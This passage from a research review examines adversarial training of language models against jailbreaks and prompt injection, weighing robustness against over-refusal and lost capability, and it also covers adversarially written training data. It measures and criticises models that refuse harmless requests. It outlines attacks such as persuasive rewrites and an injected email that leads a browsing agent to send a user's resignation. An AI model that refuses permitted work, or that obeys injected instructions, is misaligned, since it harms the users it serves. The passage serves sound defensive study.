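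Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, with MixAT three times, changing only the seed. The three models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest, while their average multiple-choice scores stayed between 63.8% and 64.4%. With this much variation, comparing one run of each method can't establish even a 20-point difference on XSTest. The general rise in refusals is much more certain, because it appears in all seven models in Hu and colleagues' table that were trained against an embedding or latent adversary.

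The size of the rise differs between studies. Hu and colleagues report that undefended Llama-3-8B answers 66.0% of XSTest, while Dékány and colleagues report 98.0%. After CAT, the figures are 46.4% and 48.4%, so the loss is about 20 points in the first study and 50 in the second. Both teams also tested the same published model from latent adversarial training, and got 44.4% and 63.6%. Dékány and colleagues counted only refusals as failures. Different scoring rules are the most likely cause of the gap, and they make XSTest scores from different papers impossible to compare.

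Many papers also use Xhonneux and colleagues' set of 40 simple harmless requests, so each answer is worth 2.5 percentage points. Even a model that answers all 40 could still refuse up to about 7% of similar requests. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how a model handles harder cases. Zephyr-7B trained with CAT answered 97.5% of this set but only 50.8% of XSTest.

Measurements of robustness are also noisy. Dékány and colleagues ran the same attacks on one CAT model three times, using 40 harmful requests. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the requests in the first run, 40% in the second and 55% in the third.

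### Robustness and refusals in R2D2 and WARDEN

Dékány and colleagues compared MixAT with R2D2 on Zephyr-7B, using seven attacks.

| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | XSTest | 40 harmless requests | Broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.2 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 54.8 | 50.8 | 97.5 | 70.0 |
| MixAT | 55.8 | 74.0 | 97.5 | 15.0 |

R2D2 has the highest MMLU score of the three defended models and refuses by far the most. (Xhonneux and colleagues' count by hand was 42.5% rather than 30.0%.) MixAT is better than R2D2 on every measure except MMLU, where the 0.3-point difference is noise. R2D2 resisted all the attacks like those it was trained on but failed against most of the persuasive rewrites. Much of its refusing therefore turned away ordinary users without stopping attackers who wrote fluent English.

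R2D2 also falls behind undefended Zephyr on MMLU when testers format the questions as part of a conversation. R2D2's score drops from 56.1% to 47.8%, while Zephyr's barely changes, from 56.2% to 55.6%. Refusals probably explain much of R2D2's drop. Zephyr is an imperfect control because the two models share a base model but had different chat training.

WARDEN's results include both extremes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the success rates of four attacks on 40 harmful requests and measured over-refusal on 40 harmless requests.

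| Model and training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 5.0 | 100 | 64.9 |
| CAT | 6.3 | 100 | 64.2 |
| CAT with WARDEN, $\tau$ learned | 0 | 65 | 63.6 |
| CAT with WARDEN, $\tau$ calculated | 4.5 | 100 | 64.0 |
| MixAT | 3.1 | 90 | 63.5 |
| MixAT with WARDEN, $\tau$ learned | 1.3 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 85.6 | 100 | 59.1 |
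| CAPO | 22.6 | 97.5 | 58.2 |
| CAPO with WARDEN, $\tau$ learned | 19.8 | 55 | 56.4 |
| CAPO with WARDEN, $\tau$ calculated | 12.1 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
| MixAT | 1.3 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| MixAT with WARDEN, $\tau$ learned | 0 | 100 | 57.4 |

One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests, all of which the undefended model had answered. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points, so a developer who checked only exam scores would have missed the problem. CAPO with WARDEN did worse on Zephyr-7B. The model refused about half of the harmless requests, and at least one attack in nine still worked.

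Zephyr-7B trained using MixAT with WARDEN resisted all four attacks and answered all 40 harmless requests. That is a good result, but both tests were easy. The harmless requests fail to detect most over-refusal, and the attacks did not include prompts written by a diffusion language model. Such prompts succeeded on 77% of Hu and colleagues' harmful requests against a model trained with a version of MixAT.

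### When exam scores collapse

Keeping exam losses small depends on careful tuning. Dékány and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B with the public code for latent adversarial training, and it scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A version with a KL penalty still scored 55.4% on MMLU but fell from 81.0% to 50.3% on ARC-Easy. They also tried to reproduce the published Llama-3-8B model, but their version scored much worse than the original. The collapse may therefore be due more to poor settings than to the method.

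Xhonneux and colleagues varied CAPO's settings on Gemma and saw a similar range. Some models were robust but scored close to zero on MMLU, while others kept their full score and were no harder to attack than before. Published results come from the settings that worked well in such searches, and a team training a new model would have to find the right settings for itself.

Tamper-resistance training, which prepares open models for an adversary who later fine-tunes their weights, can do more damage to general capability. Some of these methods sharply lower scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

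### Whether prompts or perturbations cause the refusals

Some training combines rewritten prompts with perturbed embeddings, and researchers have tested each alone. On Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues' generated prompts lowered the XSTest score from 66.0% to 53.6% without perturbing embeddings. Adding the embedding adversary lowered it to 46.4%. The total loss was 19.6 points, but the successive drops of 12.4 and 7.2 points may not measure the separate effects of the prompts and the adversary.

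CAT's result undermines that division, because CAT used the embedding adversary without the generated prompts and also scored 46.4%. Either change alone increases refusals, and the embedding adversary can account for the whole loss by itself. Hu and colleagues chose the generated prompts because those prompts broke the model, so their ablation still contains a kind of adversary. Neither team trained a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests without an adversary, which would show how much refusal training alone contributes.

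Dékány and colleagues ran the same comparison on six models, so their results are less likely to be due to chance. The table shows the averages. MT-Bench uses GPT-4o to score the quality of replies in short conversations.

| Training | MMLU | XSTest | MT-Bench | Broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 98.1 | 73.5 | 98.3 |
| Persuasive rewrites only | 65.3 | 86.6 | 62.4 | 83.3 |
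| Embedding adversary only (CAT) | 63.8 | 55.8 | 64.4 | 83.8 |
| Both (MixAT) | 64.6 | 52.7 | 59.5 | 21.3 |

The embedding adversary causes most of the refusals here too. Adding rewrites to it makes the models far more robust and lowers their XSTest scores by only about three more points. DAT's generated prompts had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B.

One plausible explanation is that perturbing a short, blunt request spreads the refusal to everything nearby in embedding space, including harmless requests with similar words. A run on Zephyr-7B supports this. When the adversary perturbed only rewritten requests, the model answered 93.6% of XSTest, and 12.5% of the harmful requests succeeded under at least one attack. With the usual half-and-half mixture, the figures were 74.0% and 15.0%. MixAT's results vary too much between seeds for one run to settle the matter, but repeating it would take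 little compute.

### Worse replies with the same exam scores

MT-Bench scores follow a different pattern from XSTest scores. Training on the persuasive rewrites alone, which caused few refusals, lowered the MT-Bench score by 11 points, and adding the embedding adversary lowered it by only 3 more. Much of the loss must come from something all the trained models share, and imitation of UltraChat is the obvious candidate. Newer models such as Qwen2.5 may write better replies than the older ChatGPT model whose conversations they learned to copy.

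The KL-penalty version of latent adversarial training fits this explanation. When Dékány and colleagues retrained three models with it, MT-Bench scores went from 61.4 to 62.1 on Zephyr-7B, from 73.3 to 72.2 on Llama-3-8B and from 85.3 to 82.6 on Qwen2.5-14B. These models were also much easier to attack than those trained with MixAT, and their training was shorter, so the penalty may not be the only reason their scores stayed close to the originals.

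Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found larger losses on AlpacaEval, a chat test that compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. They used win rates corrected for reply length, with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

| Model | Before training | After CAT | After CAT with their added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
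| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT lowered the win rate by an average of 35 points. Mistral-7B's fell by 75, although Xhonneux and colleagues had found that CAT lowered an earlier version's MMLU score by only 3.6 points. A model can evidently become nearly useless as an assistant while keeping almost all of its knowledge.

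However, a win rate doesn't show whether a model refused or answered poorly. Fu and Wang also didn't train a control on the same conversations without attacks, so some of the loss could come from imitating UltraChat, as on MT-Bench. The attacks could account for anywhere from a small part of the loss to nearly all of it.

Tests of other kinds of defence show why developers should measure a defence in several ways. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 filters and prompt-rewriting systems on safety, task accuracy, refusal of harmless requests and the computation needed to run them. None of the 11 changes the model's weights, so the results apply to adversarial training only by analogy. One system, which has the model examine each request before answering, let through at most 2% of unsafe requests on five of six models. On Gemma-2-9B it also refused more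 than half of XSTest's harmless prompts, and it lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro. A simple filter for statistically unusual text hardly affected reasoning, but it blocked few unsafe requests and rejected many ordinary ones. A system that tries several altered copies of each prompt needed the most computation to run. Adversarial training avoids this extra computation because it is finished before anyone uses the model.

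### Ways to reduce the loss

The simplest remedy is to give the KL penalty more weight. Hu and colleagues varied the penalty and the number of attack steps on Llama-3-8B and measured both XSTest compliance and resistance to prompts from a diffusion model. When they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the undefended model, it was still about as robust as earlier methods. But those methods were weak, since the diffusion model's prompts broke them 77% to 94% of the time in the main tests. A heavier penalty therefore restores helpfulness mostly by reducing robustness.

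Improving the training prompts helps more. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of this attack fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective. These results fit the theoretical argument that robust learning needs more data. Better prompts improve the trade-off but don't restore compliance to its original level.

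Developers can also adjust a model after training. MixAT leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. Dékány and colleagues multiplied that addition by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

At $\lambda=0$ the model is undefended, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the model that training produced. On Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse far too many harmless requests. Like the KL penalty, this factor mainly selects a point on an existing trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but unlike the penalty, it lets a developer try many values without retraining.

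Fu and Wang based their added penalty on a theorem about simplified transformers that links robustness to how evenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. The penalty nearly doubled the win rates of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B after CAT but made the models somewhat less robust. One attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. The penalty lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate by another 16 points.

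The gains may not come from the penalty, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in the new version. That change alone would probably make a model more helpful and less robust. Increasing the penalty's strength fivefold had no consistent effect on either measure. Fu and Wang attribute this to the optimiser, but it would also happen if the penalty did little.

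Reinforcement learning can address needless refusals more directly, by rewarding a model for answering harmless requests well. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, applied it to a small model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, one reward encourages the model to consider a harmful interpretation in its reasoning, up to a limit, and another requires the final answer to be safe. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for a helpful answer, so a needless refusal scores badly. The idea is that a model is less likely to refuse an ambiguous request because of its wording if it has considered both the harmful and the harmless reading.

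The rewards have to apply to separate parts of the reply. When Kim and Kumar applied their sum to the whole reply, the model's reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers became less helpful. With separate rewards, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of similar size, and performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model from an earlier method. The adversary here is the model's own reasoning rather than a perturbation of its embeddings, so the result doesn't show that CAT or DAT could match it. But the method rewards good answers instead of training the model to imitate someone else's conversations, so it addresses both the refusals and a likely cause of the fall in chat quality.

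Developers could also include harmless requests that sound dangerous in the retain set. Circuit breakers come closest to testing this. Their training included XSTest, and models with the defense scored the same on it as models without it. A fair test would train on one collection of such requests and evaluate on another written by different people.

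## Reports from the developers of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, have applied adversarial training to much stronger models than the open ones in those experiments. Their main concern is prompt injection, and they usually train on ordinary tasks at the same time. They report little or no loss on exams, although OpenAI's most detailed results show a modest fall in chat quality. Most of their comparisons are with an earlier version of the model, so the figures measure the combined effect of adversarial training and the rest of the training recipe.

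### Ranking instructions by their source

One defence against prompt injection is to teach a model how far to trust each source of text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to rank its sources by trust. In a later version, OpenAI ranks the system message first, followed by the application's developer, the user, and the results of tools such as web search.

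Guo and colleagues define the acceptable replies one source at a time, from the highest rank to the lowest. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions of source $i$. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

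Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format, while the user asks for Spanish and a web page contains an instruction to answer in plain text. The model should reply in JSON with Spanish text, since those two instructions are compatible. It should ignore the web page's instruction, which conflicts with the JSON requirement. A model that followed only the highest-ranking source would break the rule by ignoring the user's request for Spanish.

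Wallace and colleagues built training data for both cases. They split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, gave the parts different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest-ranking source. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They also used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant misleading instructions in search results. They trained this attacker against the original model rather than the updated one, so this was adversarial training with a single round of attacks.

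Wallace and colleagues compared the defended model with a nearly matched control, a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they fine-tuned in a similar way on the ordinary data alone. The defended model was 63% better at keeping its system message secret and over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, although its training data contained none. They describe the two models' scores as comparable on three tests of trivia and text completion but give no numbers, so a small loss may have gone unreported. The defended model followed compatible instructions nearly as often as the control on most tests, but it more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Open chat models later showed the same combination of intact exam scores and extra refusals.

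Wallace and colleagues trained the model to ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools. That suits a model that reads web pages only for facts, but an agent that installs software has to follow the steps in the software's documentation. Trivia tests would also have missed this loss. Wallace and colleagues left a more fine-grained rule to later work.

### Making refusal a losing strategy

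*IH-Challenge*, which OpenAI released in March 2026, trains GPT-5-Mini on the same ranking with a stronger adversary. The adversary is a model whose weights stay fixed, but its attacks get harder during training because it tests them on GPT-5-Mini, which keeps improving.

Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the underlying tasks easy. A system message might require the word "kiwi" in every reply, ban emoji or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. With hard tasks, the attacker could win by making them even harder, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. The model would then lose reward for counting badly rather than for ranking instructions badly.

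The grader is a program because language models make unreliable judges. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the system message told the model to answer only "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge scored this as a win for the attacker. Training on such verdicts would teach the model to make mistakes, much as wrongly labelled pictures teach an image classifier to make them.

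The tasks fall into four groups. Tasks in the first group impose one constraint, and those in the second combine two to six. In the third, the model must extract something from a message and report it in an exact format. In the fourth, the attacker rewrites a harmless request so that it seems to break a rule, and the model fails if it refuses. For example, the system message may forbid the model to reveal its PIN while the user asks for a dummy PIN to use in testing. The adversary therefore searches for needless refusals as well as disobedience, whereas the adversaries in the embedding experiments on open models searched only for harmful replies.

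Guo and colleagues trained separate models on different combinations of these groups. The table gives average scores in percent, and higher is better in every column.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without anti-over-refusal tasks | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Without anti-over-refusal and single-constraint tasks | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

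The anti-over-refusal tasks lowered robustness by 1.6 points and raised helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations by 16 points. This is a far better trade-off than most of the remedies for open chat models achieved.

The refusals seem to depend more on whether the tasks reward refusing than on the presence of an adversary. Many single-constraint tasks forbid something, so a model can pass them by refusing to answer, but a refusal fails tasks that demand an exact output. When Guo and colleagues also removed the single-constraint tasks (last row), helpfulness recovered to 75.1%, even though the attacker was still present. The table has no error bars, but a difference of 14 to 16 points in helpfulness is probably too large to be noise.

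### Steady exam scores and weaker chat

The training also included a small set of ordinary tasks, such as tool use and writing, to keep the model from losing ability. The next table compares GPT-5-Mini before and after the whole procedure. All figures are percentages except the preference score.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to adaptive human attackers | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
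| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44 | 100 |
| Harmless requests like those in training | 79 | 100 |
| Harmless requests from another dataset, TensorTrust | 91 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83 | 83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 93 | 94 |
| Chat win rate against o1 | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The most convincing evidence of robustness comes from human attackers. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people, let them revise their attacks, and offered a bounty, usually $510, split among everyone who broke a given combination of model and task type. Attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time against the original model and 0.4% against the trained one, even though the attackers made more attempts per task on the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). However, these tasks resembled the training tasks, and when Guo and colleagues froze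 the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate kept climbing.

The exam results rule out a large loss of ability but not a small one. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 83% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a one-point change there is very weak evidence of a change in ability.

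Guo and colleagues do not report how many conversations the chat win rate covers. With 1,000 per model, the five-point fall would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With 200, it would be about one standard error. The preference score, which measures the style of replies, also fell, which makes a real decline more likely, though the two measures may share conversations. Guo and colleagues call these changes slight regressions. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists the same two falls in a table headed "No capability regressions", which is accurate for the exams but not for the chat results.

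The grading programs probably explain this. They check whether a reply contains "kiwi" or is valid JSON, so a dull or clumsy reply earns as much reward as a good one. Only the ordinary tasks rewarded good writing. An exam score depends on the final answer, so a change in style would hardly affect it. The adversarial tasks were also too easy to require much reasoning, so training on them was unlikely to alter the abilities that GPQA and AIME measure.

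The model may instead have learned to trust users less. Its refusals of harmless TensorTrust requests didn't increase by more than chance would explain, but that test wouldn't detect replies that only partly do what the user wants. The decline may also be unrelated to the adversary. Developers usually tune chat models to write replies that people like, and any later training with other goals could undo some of that tuning.

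A control run could separate these explanations by training GPT-5-Mini for equally long on the same easy tasks and the same ordinary tasks, but with harmless user messages in place of the attacks. If its chat win rate also fell to 66%, the cause would be the tasks rather than the attacks.

Without such a control, the ordinary tasks could hide part of the capability loss from the adversarial tasks. If the ordinary tasks alone would have raised the win rate from 71% to 74%, for example, then the adversarial tasks lowered it by eight points, not five. The ordinary tasks may also have been too few or too narrow and caused some of the decline themselves. The unchanged GPQA score is just as ambiguous, since it may combine a small loss with a small gain. The net figures are enough for a developer who plans to use the whole recipe, but they can't show whether robustness and capability conflict.

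Guo and colleagues' tests of other defences give a reason to tolerate some loss of capability from adversarial training. They tried repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text, and having a second copy of the model rewrite each reply. Both made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its average capability. On the adversarially trained model, such defences improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. A developer who skips adversarial training may therefore lose some capability to other defences, so the undefended model isn't always the right comparison.

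### Gemini 2.5 and the missing control

Google DeepMind made a stronger claim for its own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Gemini can call tools that read a user's private data, and some of those tools also bring in text written by outsiders. The company's researchers used automated attacks to write malicious instructions for realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions and carry on with the user's request.

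The attack success rate was about 47% lower than for Gemini 2.0, but one of the attacks still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The researchers nevertheless concluded that adversarial training can make a model more robust without making it less capable in general.

Their published support for the second half of that conclusion is the released model's leaderboard score of 1392. This was a strong result in May 2025, and it shows that a model can undergo adversarial training and still be highly capable. But the researchers did not publish a score for a Gemini 2.5 trained the same way without the adversarial data, which might have scored the same or, say, 20 points higher. Leaderboards of this kind rate models by how often people prefer one reply to another, and on the usual scale a model rated 20 points lower wins about 47% of direct comparisons instead of 50%. Few users would notice that difference,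 but it would be a real loss of capability, and the released model's score alone can't rule it out.

The robustness figure has the same weakness, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than its adversarial fine-tuning, and any of those differences could have made it easier or harder to attack. More capable models aren't automatically more robust, so the fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

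A leaderboard score is also a poor measure of the abilities most at risk. Training against prompt injection changes how a model treats instructions inside documents and tool results. The most likely side effect is that the model ignores legitimate instructions, such as a colleague's request in an email the user has asked it to handle. A better test would give both versions of the model agent tasks that require following such instructions, and count how many each one completes.

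### Adversarial training in released agents

Developers now use adversarial training in their products. Google lists it among several layers of defence for Gemini. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trains the agent in its Atlas web browser. An attacking model generates a malicious web page or email, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent against these attacks, prioritising those that currently succeed. One such attack was an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

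OpenAI gave the retrained agent to every Atlas user. The post has no capability figures, but the release is some evidence that the training didn't make the agent obviously worse at browsing, since OpenAI competes on how useful its agent is and would be unlikely to ship such a version. The agent may still have lost some capability, because OpenAI had good reason to accept worse performance in exchange for preventing attacks that could, for example, make the agent send a resignation on a user's behalf.

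Released models are also a biased sample. If a training run damages a model, its developer can change the settings and try again, and outsiders may never hear of the first attempt. Academic teams published some failures with open models, including runs that reduced exam scores to the level of guessing. A successful release shows that a skilled team with a large budget can find settings that work, but it doesn't show that a typical attempt will succeed.

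OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by an attacking model called GPT-Red. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

Most of that training data comes from ordinary tasks in OpenAI's existing collection, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code. The researchers pause the task and let the attacker alter one tool result or a few files that an outsider could plausibly control. The model is rewarded for ignoring the malicious instruction and completing the original task. It gets no reward if it refuses to continue or is too cautious to use the altered material at all. This design therefore creates a much stronger incentive to preserve general capability than *IH-Challenge*, where the grading programs checked only simple constraints.

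OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) acknowledges that a model can appear safer by doing less. It reports testing general capabilities and over-refusal, and concludes that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". This is plausible given how the training works. However, the robustness results compare GPT-5.6 with earlier releases, and Wallace and colleagues had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to the training of production models since as early as GPT-5.2. The recent releases were therefore all adversarially trained, and comparing them can't reveal a loss of capability that they all share.

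OpenAI continued the same approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes robustness and capability figures for Astra and for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injections resisted (%) | 96.23 | 99.79 |
| Attack success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan benchmark (%) | 27.0 | 8.5 |
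| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians' work) | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |

On OpenAI's own test, the share of successful injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan, an outside security company, found a smaller improvement on its benchmark of 1,810 attacks, and some of that improvement may come from additional safeguards in the version it tested. The health scores, which OpenAI adjusts for reply length, all rose. OpenAI also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones.

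In most of the experiments on open chat models, refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones. Astra is good evidence that this doesn't have to happen, but weak evidence that adversarial training did no harm to general capability. Astra is a newer model with better general training, and the gains from that could easily outweigh a loss from adversarial training. If general training had added six points on HealthBench Professional and adversarial training had removed two, OpenAI would have observed the same gain of about four.

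OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests, those with both harmless and harmful uses, from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The flag is based on the account's history, which is harder to fake than the phrasing that might distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner. The extra refusals affect only flagged users, including any OpenAI flagged by mistake.

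## Experiments on training data written by people to fool a model

OpenAI and Google have published little about how their models would have performed after the same training without an adversary. Research on data written to fool a model includes that control more often, because a team can pay some people to write such examples and others to write ordinary ones. In these experiments, training on data written to fool a model nearly always improved results on tests of the same kind. On ordinary tests from other sources, models trained on this data sometimes did worse than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples, and sometimes better.

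### How people write and check the examples

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A paid writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The current model then classified the hypothesis, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. For a passage contrasting melee weapons with ranged weapons, one writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly judged that this followed from the passage.

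Writers earn a bonus for fooling the model, but only if other people agree with the writer's label. Otherwise, writers could earn it by mislabelling easy examples. Two people check each example that fools the model, and a third decides if they disagree.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples, then had writers try to fool it. In the second and third rounds, writers faced several versions of the model in turn, which made it harder to exploit the quirks of any one version. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third, even though the third round used more varied passages. The training set also includes attempts that the model got right, whose labels nobody checked, while the test set contains only checked examples that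 fooled it.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform for four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

### The argument from surface patterns

People who write examples on request leave clues in them that can let a model score well without doing the task. For instance, a hypothesis that contradicts its passage is more likely to contain a negation. Nie and colleagues trained the encoder RoBERTa on two ordinary inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, but hid the passages. The model correctly labelled 71.8% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 62.0% of MNLI's, when guessing would get 33%.

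The case for adversarial writing is that people can easily exploit such shortcuts. If a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction, a writer can fool it with a negated hypothesis that follows from the passage. Adding enough of these examples to the training data makes negation an unreliable clue, so the writers have to find another weakness. Kiela and colleagues argue that repeating this process indefinitely would fix any bias in the model.

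Nie and colleagues tested their adversarial data by substituting it for about 163,000 of the 943,000 SNLI and MNLI training examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on first-round adversarial examples and from 31.1% to 40.5% on third-round ones. On SNLI it went from 93.2% to 93.3%, and on MNLI it stayed at 90.8%. A change of 0.1 points is well within chance, so the better conclusion is that the swap did not reduce accuracy on these ordinary tests, though Nie and colleagues describe the result as an improvement there too.

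The gain was clearer in numerical reasoning, where adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its score on antonyms rose by four or five points, and its scores on negation, word overlap and spelling errors changed by less than a point. Writers had often used numbers to fool the first model, and 38% of a sample of first-round examples depended on them, so RoBERTa learned what the writers had concentrated on. This comparison did not hold the amount of data constant, but more data alone would be unlikely to help numerical reasoning so much and the other skills so little.

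Another of their results weakens the claim that training on these data teaches models the task instead of surface patterns. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second-round test and 44.4% on the third. A version given only the hypotheses, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%, so the gain from reading the passages was small enough to be due to chance. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are too hard for these models. But RoBERTa had scored only 25.4% and 22.1% before it trained on adversarial data, and much of the rise could have come from new clues in the hypotheses.

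### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a much better controlled experiment with 984 workers. The researchers randomly assigned question writers to fool BERT, to fool another encoder called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and marked the answers in the text. Writers earned $0.75 per passage, and those who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it.

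A model's answer may differ slightly from the writer's without being wrong, so the team scored the overlap between them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer, and $R$ is the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. If the writer marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1, and $F_1$ is 80%. A question counted as fooling the model when $F_1$ was below 40%.

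Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets from the same passages, each with about 11,300 questions. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second set contained the same number of questions as the first, chosen at random from the passage's five, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third set contained the same number from the ordinary writers.

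Training on adversarial data helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of questions from an earlier collection written to fool it after training on adversarial data, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. The pattern reversed on 12 tests from other sources, most of them collected without an adversary. BERT did significantly worse on nine of the 12 after training on adversarial data. On BioASQ, a biomedical test, it scored 23.5% after training on adversarial questions and 35.1% after training on ordinary ones. The table gives the average share of exactly right answers across all 12 tests, calculated from Kaushik and colleagues' results. The "existing" data are 23,100 questions from an older collection.

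| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 |
| Random questions from the adversarial writers | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 33.2 | 43.9 |
| Existing data only | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| Existing data + questions that fooled BERT | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Existing data + random adversarial questions | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Existing data + ordinary questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |

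Randomly chosen questions from the adversarial writers were much better training data than those that had fooled the model, and almost as good as ordinary questions. Mixing in existing data narrowed the remaining gap from 3.0 points to 1.8 for BERT and from 1.3 to 0.7 for RoBERTa.

RoBERTa's results with the fooling questions are worse. Adding them to the existing data lowered its average from 46.6% to 42.2%, even though it then had 50% more examples. Adding ordinary questions instead, as a matched control, raised the average to 47.7%, which is 5.5 points higher than with the fooling questions. Mixing the fooling questions with ordinary data therefore did not prevent a loss of capability.

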